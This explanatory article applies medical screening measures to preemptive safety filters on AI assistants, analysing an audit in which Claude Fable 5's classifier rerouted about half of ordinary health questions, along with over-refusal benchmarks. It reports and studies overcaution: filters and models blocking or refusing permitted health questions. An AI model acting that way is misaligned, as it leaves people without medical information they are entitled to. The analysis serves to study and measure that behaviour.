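# Costs of Overcautious Preemptive Blocking in Medical AI Assistants

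## Blocking before an answer, and how it resembles medical screening

Preemptive blocking means stopping or rerouting a question to an AI assistant before the assistant's main model produces any answer. Developers do it because a few users want help with something dangerous, and because some answers could injure the person who asked. Health questions are difficult to handle because the vocabulary of illness (bacteria, toxins, doses) overlaps with that of poisoning and biological weapons. They are also very common. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* cites OpenAI's figure that a quarter of ChatGPT's then 800 million weekly users sent a prompt about healthcare each week.

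Doctors have long screened large numbers of mostly healthy people for diseases that few of them have. Epidemiologists have developed ways to tell whether this screening does more good than harm. A blocking filter screens questions in a similar way, so the same methods can help describe its mistakes and judge it, though the comparison is imperfect.

### One question through an assistant

Suppose a woman uploads a urine test result that names the bacterium *E. coli* and asks an assistant what it means. A classifier, a machine-learning model that sorts text into categories, checks her question first. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, distinguishes classifiers that read the input (the user's question) from those that read the output (the model's reply). Preemptive blocking relies on the input check, which can cover more than the woman typed. On Claude Fable 5, which the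 AI company Anthropic launched in June 2026, the classifiers cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Her lab report could therefore trigger a block even if her own words would not.

The classifier scores the text and compares the score with a threshold to reach a decision. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that gives the text a score between 0 and 1 for each of seven categories of harm, and flags it in any category where the score passes a threshold, set to 0.5 by default. An operator can make the classifier flag more or less text by changing the threshold, without retraining.

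If the classifier does not fire, the main model answers. If it fires, the system may send the question to a less capable model, which may still answer it (fallback), or the user may get no substantive answer from any model (refusal). Which of these happens can depend on settings unrelated to the question. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged Fable 5 question goes by default to one of the company's Opus models, and the user sees a notice of the switch. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who build their own products on Fable 5 have to set up fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged question returns a refusal code. Even with fallback set up, the refusal stands if the second model is overloaded, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The same classifier, firing on the same lab report, could therefore leave the woman with a weaker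 model's answer in one app and no answer in another.

### Other ways of not answering

An answer that stops midway is one of several other events that look much like a block to the user. It isn't preemptive blocking, because the main model has already started to reply when a classifier intervenes. Anthropic tells developers to treat the fragment as incomplete and discard it, but a user watching the text appear may already have read it. If the question was about a medicine, the fragment might include the dose but not the warning that was meant to follow.

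The main model can also refuse a request itself, because its developer trained it to. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI traditionally trained models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. They found this approach brittle when intent is unclear, and proposed training that focuses on the safety of the answer, so that a model can reply in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains to developers that a classifier's refusal carries a code that software can count, whereas a refusal written by the model is ordinary text. Counting only the codes therefore misses the model's own refusals. It can also overstate how many requests go unanswered, because Anthropic's documentation applies the word "refusal" to every request that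 a classifier declines, even if another model then answers it.

Abstention differs from blocking in its motive. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention broadly as any refusal to answer a query and gives three grounds for it: the question is ambiguous or unanswerable, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would violate human values, including safety. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) keeps the same three. For health questions, it is better to reserve the word for withholding an answer because it may be wrong. Better medical knowledge would solve the problem for a model that withholds a dose because the dose may be wrong, but not for a filter that blocks the question because the asker might intend to poison someone.

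### Two reasons for blocking

Developers block questions partly because the asker may misuse the answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this reason for the company's biology classifiers, explaining that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give someone who wanted to make a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. But the asker's intent is often unclear from the wording of a question. In OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, for example, a user asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July or building explosives.

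An answer may also hurt the person who asked for it. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down Tessa, a chatbot on its website, after the chatbot gave dieting advice to people looking for help with eating disorders. *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025) proposes a filter for health assistants that first runs a fast match against a list of forbidden patterns. A language model then applies a written policy and audits its own answer.

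The same classifier often screens for both misuse and bad advice. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), a filter for conversations that include images, has 13 categories, including "Indiscriminate Weapons" and "Specialized Advice", which covers medical advice. But the two risks can call for opposite remedies. Falling back to a weaker model makes misuse less likely, because the danger there is a correct and detailed answer, which a weaker model is less able to give. A weaker model will probably also make more mistakes, so if a question was blocked to prevent bad advice, the fallback could increase that risk. Some questions carry both risks. A correct answer about the lethal dose of a painkiller could help someone end their life, but it could also help a parent judge whether a child who has swallowed tablets needs an ambulance.

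### What screening is

Screening looks for disease in people who have no symptoms of it. *NHS screening explained*, guidance on Britain's National Health Service programmes, describes it as identifying apparently healthy people who may have an increased chance of a condition, then offering them information, further tests and treatment. The UK NSC, the committee that advises British ministers on screening, distinguishes it from routine care, in which a patient comes to a clinician with a complaint.

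The NHS guidance likens a screening test to a sieve. Most people pass through, and the few who remain go on to further investigation. A positive screening result is not a diagnosis. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) contrasts screening tests with diagnostic tests, which doctors regard as definitive. Screening tests are typically cheaper, quicker and less invasive, but they are imperfect.

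In England, the NHS invites women to be screened for breast cancer with a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years from their early fifties until they turn 71. According to *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, 96 of every 100 women screened need no further tests. The other four come back for more X-rays, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy, and one of them has cancer. Three out of four positive results are therefore false alarms, but the NHS runs the programme because it saves lives. Mammograms also occasionally miss a cancer.

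For an AI assistant, a question corresponds to the woman being screened, a harmful request to the cancer, and a block to the positive result.

### The two-by-two table

Any test that gives a yes or a no has four possible outcomes. In an invented example, 10 out of 1,000 questions are harmful, and the filter blocks 9 of those along with 99 harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless questions | Total |
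|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) | 108 |
| Let through | 1 (false negative) | 891 (true negatives) | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Six rates follow from these figures.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all questions that are harmful | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% |
| Sensitivity | Share of harmful requests that the filter blocks | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
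| Specificity | Share of harmless questions that the filter lets through | 891 ÷ 990 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless questions that the filter blocks (one minus specificity) | 99 ÷ 990 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of blocked questions that were harmful | 9 ÷ 108 = 8.3% |
| Flag rate | Share of all questions on which the filter fires, rightly or wrongly | 108 ÷ 1,000 = 10.8% |

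Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both divide the same nine true positives, sensitivity by the number of harmful requests and positive predictive value by the number of blocked requests. Trevethan illustrates the mistake by noting that a dog probably has four legs, but an animal with four legs is probably not a dog. In the filter example, nine in ten harmful requests are caught, but only one in twelve blocked requests is harmful.

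Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the filter classifies 900 of the 1,000 questions correctly, making it 90% accurate, while a filter that never fired would be 99% accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy because, when most cases are harmless, correct negatives can keep the score high even if the filter misses much of the real risk. It calls sensitivity "risk recall" and positive predictive value "risk precision". *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for AI safety filters, reports false-positive and false-negative rates, which mean the same as in medicine.

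A company's logs supply the totals on the right of the table, 108 blocked and 892 let through, but somebody has to establish which questions were harmful. In medicine, a more authoritative test, called the reference standard, is used to establish who has the condition. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is expert review of a sample that includes conversations the filter let through. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot, clinicians labelled a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the automated verdicts. The study used their labels to calculate the sensitivity, specificity and predictive values of an AI judge that looked for signs of suicide risk and self-harm.

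Without such labels, the flag rate is often the only figure available. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct blocks and false alarms. It is also measured per session, and a session may contain many questions on many subjects, so readers cannot use it to estimate how likely a health question is to be blocked.

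### The argument from screening

The comparison yields an argument with three premises:

1. A blocking filter is a test, and most of the questions that go through it are harmless.
2. The test makes errors in both directions, and both kinds of error have costs.
3. The right measure of such a test is its net effect, meaning its benefits less its harms, and not the number of harmful requests it catches.

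If all three hold, a developer who reports only that a filter stops 90% of harmful requests has not shown that the filter is worth having.

The first premise is a claim about who writes to assistants and why. The second rests on a general fact about classification, which the technology writer Mike Loukides applies to AI guardrails: the only way to be certain that nothing dangerous gets through is to reject everything. The costs of misclassification are familiar in medicine. *The pros and cons of screening*, another piece of British government guidance, mentions false reassurance for people who are ill, and worry and needless invasive tests for people who are well. It adds that these harms add up quickly when a programme tests large numbers every year. The same is true of an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, where even a low false-positive rate means a great many blocked questions.

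The third premise comes from screening policy. According to Cancer Research UK (2025), Britain's screening committee exists to make sure that programmes start only when the benefits to the public clearly outweigh the harms. The European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *Screening* similarly argues that when new technology makes it possible to test for something, that ability is not a sufficient reason to do it.

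None of this implies that filters block too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 expecting many false positives in biology, and accepted them because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. Giving 99 people a weaker answer about their lab results may be justified if the one harmful request that slips through in the table could lead to an epidemic, but probably isn't if it could lead to very little. The filter makes nine successful blocks in either case, so counting them can't show whether the false positives are justified.

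## Harmless health questions that are stopped: definition and measurement

A false positive is a harmless question that the filter blocks, even if a weaker model then answers it. Feinstein's *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests* credits Yerushalmy with introducing the term specificity in 1947 and describes it as a test's capacity for correct diagnosis in "confirmed negative cases". A blocking filter's false-positive rate should therefore cover only questions that someone has confirmed to be harmless without relying on the filter's output.

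Researchers can usually tell whether a system declined a question. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many language models, two judges' scores for refusals of safe prompts had a correlation of 0.99. Confirming that a question was harmless is much harder, and studies of health questions have mostly assumed harmlessness or relied on other AI models to judge it.

### Four cases that test the definition

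The simplest kind of false positive is a filter error. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, found that the filter on Claude Fable 5 rerouted the question "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but let through the same question about high blood pressure. Neither question would help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic describes false positives as cases where its classifiers fire on "out-of-scope content", meaning content outside the topics it wants to restrict, and the rerouted question seems to fit that description.

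Some blocks on harmless questions are deliberate. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get past. It calls this band of requests the safety margin.

A block on a harmless request is a false positive even if the developer deliberately set the filter to block requests in a safety margin. The term is used the same way in medical testing. If a laboratory lowers the cut-off on a blood test to miss fewer cancers, the extra positive results in healthy people are still false positives, because the term depends on the people's health and not on the laboratory's intentions. Anthropic also calls its safety-margin blocks false positives. A few requests in the margin will turn out to be harmful, and blocks on those are true positives. Outsiders would struggle to count deliberate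 blocks separately in any case, since someone whose question about blue lips is blocked can't tell whether the filter misread it or deliberately blocked it as part of the margin.

A dual-use question from an honest researcher is harder to classify. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 biology research prompts in sets of three. The prompts in one set ask for a protein that binds tightly to increasingly dangerous targets: a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin on the US list of restricted agents. A protein that binds a toxin could be the start of an antidote, so an honest researcher might well ask for one. Across 19 models, refusal rates on these prompts ran from under 1% to about 95%. *RefusalBench* scores a refusal in the most dangerous group as a true positive, even though the prompts describe legitimate research. Anthropic's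 filter also blocks such questions on purpose. The company's help pages list virology, toxicology and drug design among the subjects on which Fable 5 will often fall back.

If questions are classified by whether answering them leads to harm, blocking the honest researcher's question is a false positive, even if the developer has good reasons for the block. But someone planning an attack could send the same words, and blocking that person would be a true positive. A filter that uses only the text must treat both requests alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Studies that test filters on lists of written questions have the same problem, because nobody knows who would have asked those questions. These studies can avoid it by reporting dual-use questions as a separate group.

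Finally, a harmless question that the filter blocks may still get a full answer from the fallback model. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test from June 2026, put 120 academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and to Claude Opus 4.8, then its fallback model. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With fallback on, a user would probably have received an answer to every question. The 43 blocks are still false positives, just as a mammogram that leads the NHS to recall a healthy woman is a false positive even if a second X-ray clears her within the hour. Because fallback changes the consequences of a block, a study should report how many harmless questions the filter blocked and, separately, how many got no answer.

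Fallback also makes false positives easy to overlook. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes how Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded model switches in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with work that Opus 4.8 had done. Refusals that the main model writes itself also need to be counted separately. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model very rarely refused harmless prompts in the areas it tested, but a filter could still stop many harmless questions before the model can reply.

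### The audit of Claude Fable 5

Adiniaev and colleagues in Boston measured how often Fable 5's filter rerouted ordinary health questions. They used the first 500 questions, in alphabetical order, from HealthSearchQA, a public collection of 3,173 consumer health queries. They limited the sample because Fable 5 was first available for only four days, from 9 to 12 June 2026, and they had to enter every question by hand.

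The researchers entered each question once, in a new chat with default settings. If a notice appeared before any answer text, they recorded that the filter had rerouted the question to Opus 4.8. If a safety interruption stopped an answer that Fable 5 had already begun, they recorded the answer as truncated. Two reviewers coded the 500 responses independently and agreed on 474, and a third reviewer decided the other 26.

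The filter rerouted 243 of the 500 questions, or 48.6% (95% confidence interval 44.2% to 53.0%). Fable 5 began to answer the other 257, but safety interruptions cut off 21 of those answers, leaving 236 complete (47.2% of all questions). The 48.6% excludes the 21 truncated answers because they weren't blocked preemptively. Counting those answers as well brings the share of questions stopped by a safeguard to 52.8%.

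The rate depended heavily on the subject:

| Clinical domain | Rerouted | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology | 32 of 36 | 88.9% | 74.7–95.6% |
| Reproductive health and obstetrics | 23 of 29 | 79.3% | 61.6–90.2% |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 | 68.0% | 54.2–79.2% |
| Other or general | 95 of 223 | 42.6% | 36.3–49.2% |
| Muscles and bones | 6 of 19 | 31.6% | 15.4–54.0% |
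| Ear, nose, throat and eyes | 9 of 33 | 27.3% | 15.1–44.2% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 | 26.3% | 11.8–48.8% |

Some of these groups are very small. The filter clearly treated oncology questions differently from mental health questions, but the audit can't establish whether it treated mental health questions differently from those about muscles and bones.

The type of question mattered about as much as the subject. The filter rerouted 101 of 160 questions about prognosis or severity (63.1%) and 137 of 276 that asked for a definition (49.6%), but only 1 of 55 about diagnosis or treatment (1.8%), which asked whether shortness of breath was serious. It also rerouted 27 of 30 questions containing "cancer", 21 of 22 containing "survive", 47 of 54 containing "cured" and all 10 containing "spread". It rerouted a question about surviving ovarian cancer, but Fable 5 fully answered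 one about whether a lump means cancer.

The filter appears to respond to the vocabulary of disease, but the audit can't confirm this. Questions about treatment rarely contain the biomedical terms that the filter targets, so the audit can't separate the effect of the question type from the effect of the words. Doing so would require submitting the same question in several different wordings. The preprint, *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, concluded that fallback tracked vocabulary and framing "rather than unsafe intent". The published version dropped that claim and states that the design can't identify what triggered the filter.

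The researchers also put the 500 questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which either answered or declined:

| | Gemini answered | Gemini declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's filter rerouted | 218 | 25 | 243 |
| Fable 5's filter did not reroute | 187 | 70 | 257 |
| Total | 405 | 95 | 500 |

Gemini declined 19% of the 500 questions, but only 10.3% of the 243 that Fable 5's filter had rerouted. If the two systems had stopped questions independently, both would have stopped about 46 of the same questions (243 × 95 ÷ 500), but they shared only 25. Two systems detecting the same danger should have overlapped more than chance, so at least one was probably reacting to something else. They may also have had different purposes. Anthropic designed its filter for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Gemini may have declined some questions because of the risk of bad medical advice.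 Gemini's answers don't prove that the rerouted questions were harmless, since Gemini could have missed a danger.

### How close the audit comes to a false-positive rate

The 48.6% is a flag rate. It would equal the false-positive rate if all 500 questions were harmless, but nobody independently judged whether they were. The researchers inferred that they were harmless from the questions' source, from Fable 5 answering about half of them, including some clinically similar to those flagged, and from Anthropic's statement that harmless requests can trigger the filter.

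The missing check probably makes little difference to the main result. The researchers had marked 73 questions as sensitive because they concerned emergencies, reproduction, children or mental health. Even if all 73 were dangerous and the filter rerouted every one, it would still have rerouted 170 of the remaining 427, or 40%. The real false-positive rate could be lower than that only if many of the unmarked questions were also dangerous, which seems unlikely in a collection of everyday health queries.

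The anonymous test gives some support, because it took its questions from a standard academic exam for language models, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's filter blocked all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, along with 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. It blocked 11 in virology, fewer than in high-school biology, although virology is much closer to the subjects that worry Anthropic. The groups are small, but the results suggest that the filter reacted to biology as a subject and did little to separate school lessons from specialist knowledge.

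The choice of questions could also have distorted the audit. Many HealthSearchQA questions begin with the words that determine their type, so taking them alphabetically gave the researchers too many of some types. Questions about prognosis or severity made up 32% of the sample but only 13.4% of the full collection. To correct for this, the researchers weighted the rate for each type by that type's share of the full collection. This changed the overall rate only slightly, to 48.8%. The same adjustment by clinical domain gave 47.5%. The adjustment by type relies on just seven questions about symptoms or causes to represent 265 in the full collection, but even a large error in their rate would change the overall rate by only a few percentage points.

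The audit has two other limits. The researchers didn't record whether Opus 4.8 answered the questions it received, so the audit contains no refusal rate and can't show that any user went without an answer or got a worse one. The configuration was also live for only four days, and Anthropic changed the safeguards when it restored access in July and again in August. The 48.6% figure covers only health questions and only the filter as it stood in June, which is one reason it can be so much higher than the company's figure of under 5% of sessions.

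### A benchmark made of questions that models refuse

Other researchers have measured how often models themselves refuse harmless health questions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Health-ORSC-Bench*, built a large set of prompts that sound dangerous but are supposed to be safe. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 2,306 harmful health requests from seven existing datasets and sorted them into seven categories, such as self-harm, drug abuse, and biological or chemical harm.
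2. They had Kimi-K2, a language model with few safety restrictions, rewrite the requests into 39,886 new prompts.
3. They ran the new prompts past seven moderator models, which other developers had trained to detect harmful content, and kept the 31,920 that at least four of the seven classified as harmless.
4. They tested 30 language models on the prompts and sorted the prompts by how many models refused them. The hard set contains about 1,000 prompts that ten or more models refused.

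Zhang and colleagues then calculated how often each model refused the prompts in the hard set. A selection of their results shows how much the models differed:

| Model | All categories | Biological or chemical harm | Mental abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1% | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 83.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% | 83.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 20.7% | 61.8% |
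| Meditron-7B | 6.9% | 4.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.1 was most likely to refuse prompts about biological or chemical harm, whereas Gemini 3 Pro refused few of those but most of the prompts about psychological manipulation. Developers evidently make their models cautious about different things. This may also be why Fable 5's filter and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped such different questions in the Boston audit.

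A model that rarely refuses these prompts isn't necessarily good. Qwen-Max gave an at least partly helpful answer to about 70% of the hard set, but it was less likely than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models to refuse the original harmful requests. Meditron-7B, a small medical model, rarely refused, but fewer than 10% of its answers were both safe and useful.

Filters can flag quite different shares of prompts from the same benchmark. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested an experimental filter with six open models and counted only the filter's blocks, not the models' own refusals. Depending on the model, the filter flagged 3.1% to 13.7% of 1,000 health prompts from Health-ORSC-Bench and 0.4% to 6.3% of 1,063 legal questions.

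### Refusals of ordinary medical questions

The models themselves almost never refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical AI in nine languages, counted refusals in 3,600 open-ended answers from each of four models. GPT-5.4 refused twice (0.06%), once in Portuguese and once in Japanese. Gemini 3 Flash never refused. GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate (0.44%), mostly in Swahili and Zulu. None of the four refused a question in English.

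*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) also found almost no sign of refusal when models were given medical questions with altered evidence. A judge model found no refusals in the 1,600 answers it checked. This was partly a bad sign, because the models kept answering even when a question was potentially hazardous.

GPT-5's refusal rate on the hard set is about 1,100 times GPT-5.4's rate in *HealMed*. Some of the difference could come from changes between the two versions of the model, and some from how the researchers counted refusals. *HealMed* counted a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. Zhang and colleagues searched the replies for key phrases, which may also pick up replies that begin with an apology and then help. Neither the model changes nor the counting methods seem likely to account for a thousandfold gap. Much of it probably comes from which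 questions the researchers chose and how they decided that those questions were harmless, both of which are old problems in research on medical tests.

### Spectrum bias

*Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) examines why many tests proved worthless after an optimistic introduction. One reason was that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. A test that easily separates patients with advanced cancer from healthy students may do much worse among middle-aged people with vague complaints. Epidemiologists call the resulting error spectrum bias. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) warns that a test may predict differently in the general population than in the sample where its developers first studied it.

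Spectrum bias often makes a test look better than it is. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching chapter, explains that researchers who recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to pick people whose condition is more obvious than it would be in practice. The hard set in Health-ORSC-Bench makes the models look worse instead, because it contains only prompts that at least ten of the 30 models had refused. This rule guaranteed an average refusal rate of at least one third across those models, and the actual average was about 42%.

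The hard set is still useful for comparing models, or for finding the kinds of wording that trip them up. But its refusal rates can't tell a user how likely a model is to refuse an ordinary question. That depends on how common such awkward prompts are:

overall rate = (share of awkward questions × refusal rate on them) + (share of ordinary questions × refusal rate on them)

Suppose that one in 1,000 harmless health questions resembles the hard set, and that a single model refuses 66.8% of those and 0.06% of the rest. It would refuse about 0.13% of harmless health questions overall. If one in 100 resembled the hard set, it would refuse about 0.73%. Nobody has published the true share, so the two benchmarks can't yet be combined into a rate for real users. *HealMed* may also underestimate refusals, because a medical benchmark probably leaves out many of the embarrassing, badly worded or alarming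 questions that people ask an assistant in private.

None of the 500 questions in the Fable 5 audit were chosen for having been refused by a model, so spectrum bias can't explain the audit's result in the same way. The audit's rate is far above *HealMed*'s mainly because the audit measured a broad filter placed in front of a model, while *HealMed* measured the replies of models that Fable 5's filter didn't cover.

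### A weak reference standard

Ransohoff and Feinstein also found that a test could look more accurate than it was if researchers didn't establish the true diagnosis independently of the test. Begg and McNeil (1988), reviewing research on new X-ray and scanning techniques, list the lack of a definitive reference test among the sources of bias. In Health-ORSC-Bench, the reference standard for "harmless" is a majority vote of seven moderator models. These models are themselves safety classifiers, so the benchmark in effect checks one set of AI safeguards against another. Four of the seven come from Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Google, whose language models were also among the 30 tested, and models from the same developer may make similar mistakes.

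Human reviewers checked a sample of 196 of the original harmful requests, but only to confirm the category. They didn't judge whether the rewritten prompts were harmless. Kimi-K2 was instructed to keep the intention of the original prompt while avoiding language that might set off a moderation system, so some of the rewritten prompts may be harmful requests in more obscure wording.

One prompt in the benchmark asks how to alter the colours in images of skin lesions so that they support an "illusory melanocytic story". It reads like a request to fake evidence about a mole. Fifteen models refused it, and the benchmark counts all 15 refusals as mistakes. The researchers later had another model, Grok-4, assess the answers to the hard set. It classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious, and placed some in the malicious group.

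In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 volunteers to judge a random tenth of the prompts in the hard set of OR-Bench, the general benchmark that inspired Health-ORSC-Bench. The volunteers considered about half of these prompts harmful, although OR-Bench had labelled them all harmless. They gave one of the worst ratings to a question about expressing controversial opinions online without detection.

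Better labels changed the measured refusal rates a great deal. The volunteers judged that Llama 3.1 refused roughly 58% of the sample. But it refused only about 27% of the prompts that most volunteers considered harmless, and these refusals made up 13% of the sample. The volunteers weren't experts and often disagreed with one another, so their judgments are also a weak reference standard, but they don't depend on other safety filters.

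Selecting the prompts that models refuse most often increases the share of labelling errors whenever models refuse harmful prompts more readily than harmless ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose the moderators wrongly passed about 1,600 (5%) of the 31,920 prompts in Health-ORSC-Bench. Suppose also that a harmful prompt has a 30% chance of being refused by ten or more models, and a harmless one a 2% chance. The hard set would then contain about 480 harmful prompts and 610 harmless ones. Its error rate would be 44%, compared with 5% in the whole benchmark, and many of the refusals counted as false positives in the hard set would be correct.

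Blind labelling by experts, as in the study of the mental-health chatbot, would give a firmer standard. The Fable 5 audit has 500 suitable questions, and Adiniaev and colleagues published the filter's decision on each one. If clinicians and biosecurity specialists labelled the questions without seeing those decisions, researchers could calculate a proper false-positive rate for the June filter on that sample, though Anthropic has since replaced the filter.

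## Base rates: how often a blocked question was dangerous

The chance that a blocked question was dangerous, called the filter's positive predictive value, depends on the filter's error rates and on the base rate of dangerous questions.

### The formula and an example

Suppose people send N questions, and a share b of them are harmful. A filter with sensitivity s and false-positive rate f blocks s × b × N harmful requests and f × (1 − b) × N harmless questions. Dividing the harmful blocks by all the blocks cancels N:

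positive predictive value = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

In the earlier table of 1,000 questions, 1% were harmful and the predictive value was 8.3%. Dangerous health questions are probably much rarer than 1%. The table below uses another invented example, in which 100 of a million health questions are harmful and the filter has a sensitivity of 95%. It compares a false-positive rate of 1% with one of 48.6%, the share of health questions that Claude Fable 5's filter rerouted in the Boston audit. Using that share as a false-positive rate assumes that all the audit's questions were harmless.

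| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 48.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless questions blocked | 9,999 | 485,951 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| Harmless blocks for each harmful one | 105 | 5,115 |

Better sensitivity would hardly change this. If a filter caught all 100 harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1%, only 1% of its blocks would be correct. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

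A block multiplies the odds that a question is harmful by the positive likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. The odds rise 95-fold when the false-positive rate is 1%, but only double when it is 48.6%.

### Medical tests that are usually wrong when positive

The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen argued in 1955 that nobody can judge a test by its error rates without knowing the base rate. If a condition is rare enough, assuming that nobody has it produces fewer mistakes than testing for it. In the example, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% makes 10,004 mistakes (9,999 false positives and five false negatives), while using no filter results in 100. But this count gives a blocked question about a rash the same weight as a missed request for help with a poisoning.

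Lung cancer screening saves lives despite its low predictive value. The National Lung Screening Trial, which reported its main results in 2011, tested low-dose CT scans on 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked heavily. *Circulating Biomarkers for Early Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Carcinoma Detection* gives the scan's false-positive rate in the trial as 96%, but that figure is the share of positive scans that were false, so the predictive value was about 4%. *Emerging Approaches to Complement Low-Dose Computerized Tomography for Lung Cancer Screening* puts the actual false-positive rate, the share of people without cancer who test positive, at about 20% to 25% for a first scan. The two figures are compatible. If 1% of the people scanned have a detectable cancer, and the scan finds 90% of those cancers and wrongly flags 22.5% of everyone else, then 96% of its positive results are false.

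In the trial, 356 people in the CT group died of lung cancer, compared with 443 in the group that had chest X-rays. *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?* calculates that doctors had to screen 320 people, with three annual scans each, to prevent one death. The US Preventive Services Task Force began recommending the scans for high-risk smokers in 2014, although about 24 of 25 positive results in the trial were false.

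Researchers have built models that use medical records to estimate which patients are likely to attempt suicide. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 of these models, from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models classified at least 80% of people correctly, but in most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged as high-risk went on to die by suicide. The review concluded that the models weren't ready for clinical use. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* estimated that 34 out of 35 positive predictions were false, and that the models would miss more than half of all suicides.

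Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, asked how accurate a model needs to be. They simulated two ways of helping the patients it flagged:

- Safety planning and follow-up phone calls cost $96 per patient and cut suicide attempts by 17%. They were worth the money if at least 0.07% of flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide.
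- Cognitive behavioural therapy cost $1,088 and cut attempts by 53%. It needed a predictive value of 0.2%.

Both thresholds value an extra year of healthy life at up to $150,000 and assume that treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. Even so, by these thresholds a model can be wrong about more than 99% of the people it flags and still be worth using, if the response is cheap and does some good. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, add that a low predictive value may not matter if being flagged does no harm and the response has other benefits.

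For an AI assistant, falling back to a model that is nearly as good is like the phone call, while an outright refusal burdens the user more. But the comparison makes filters look better than they are, because a phone call might help a patient who was never going to attempt suicide, whereas someone with a harmless question gains nothing from a block.

### Under 5% of sessions, and 48.6% of health questions

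Anthropic's figure of less than 5% covers sessions of every kind, while the audit's 48.6% covers individual health questions, so Adiniaev and colleagues caution against comparing the two figures directly.

The same filter can easily produce both figures. Suppose that 6% of sessions consist of a single health question, and that the filter fires on 48.6% of those sessions and 1% of all others. It would fire in about 3.9% of sessions overall. Someone with cancer might trigger it often, even though a programmer who never mentions an illness would hardly notice it.

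If real users' questions resembled the audit's, the two figures together limit how common health sessions could have been. With one question per health session, those sessions could make up at most 10% of all sessions before they alone pushed the overall rate past 5%. With three questions per session, each with an independent 48.6% chance of being blocked, the filter would fire in 86% of health sessions, and the limit would be about 6%.

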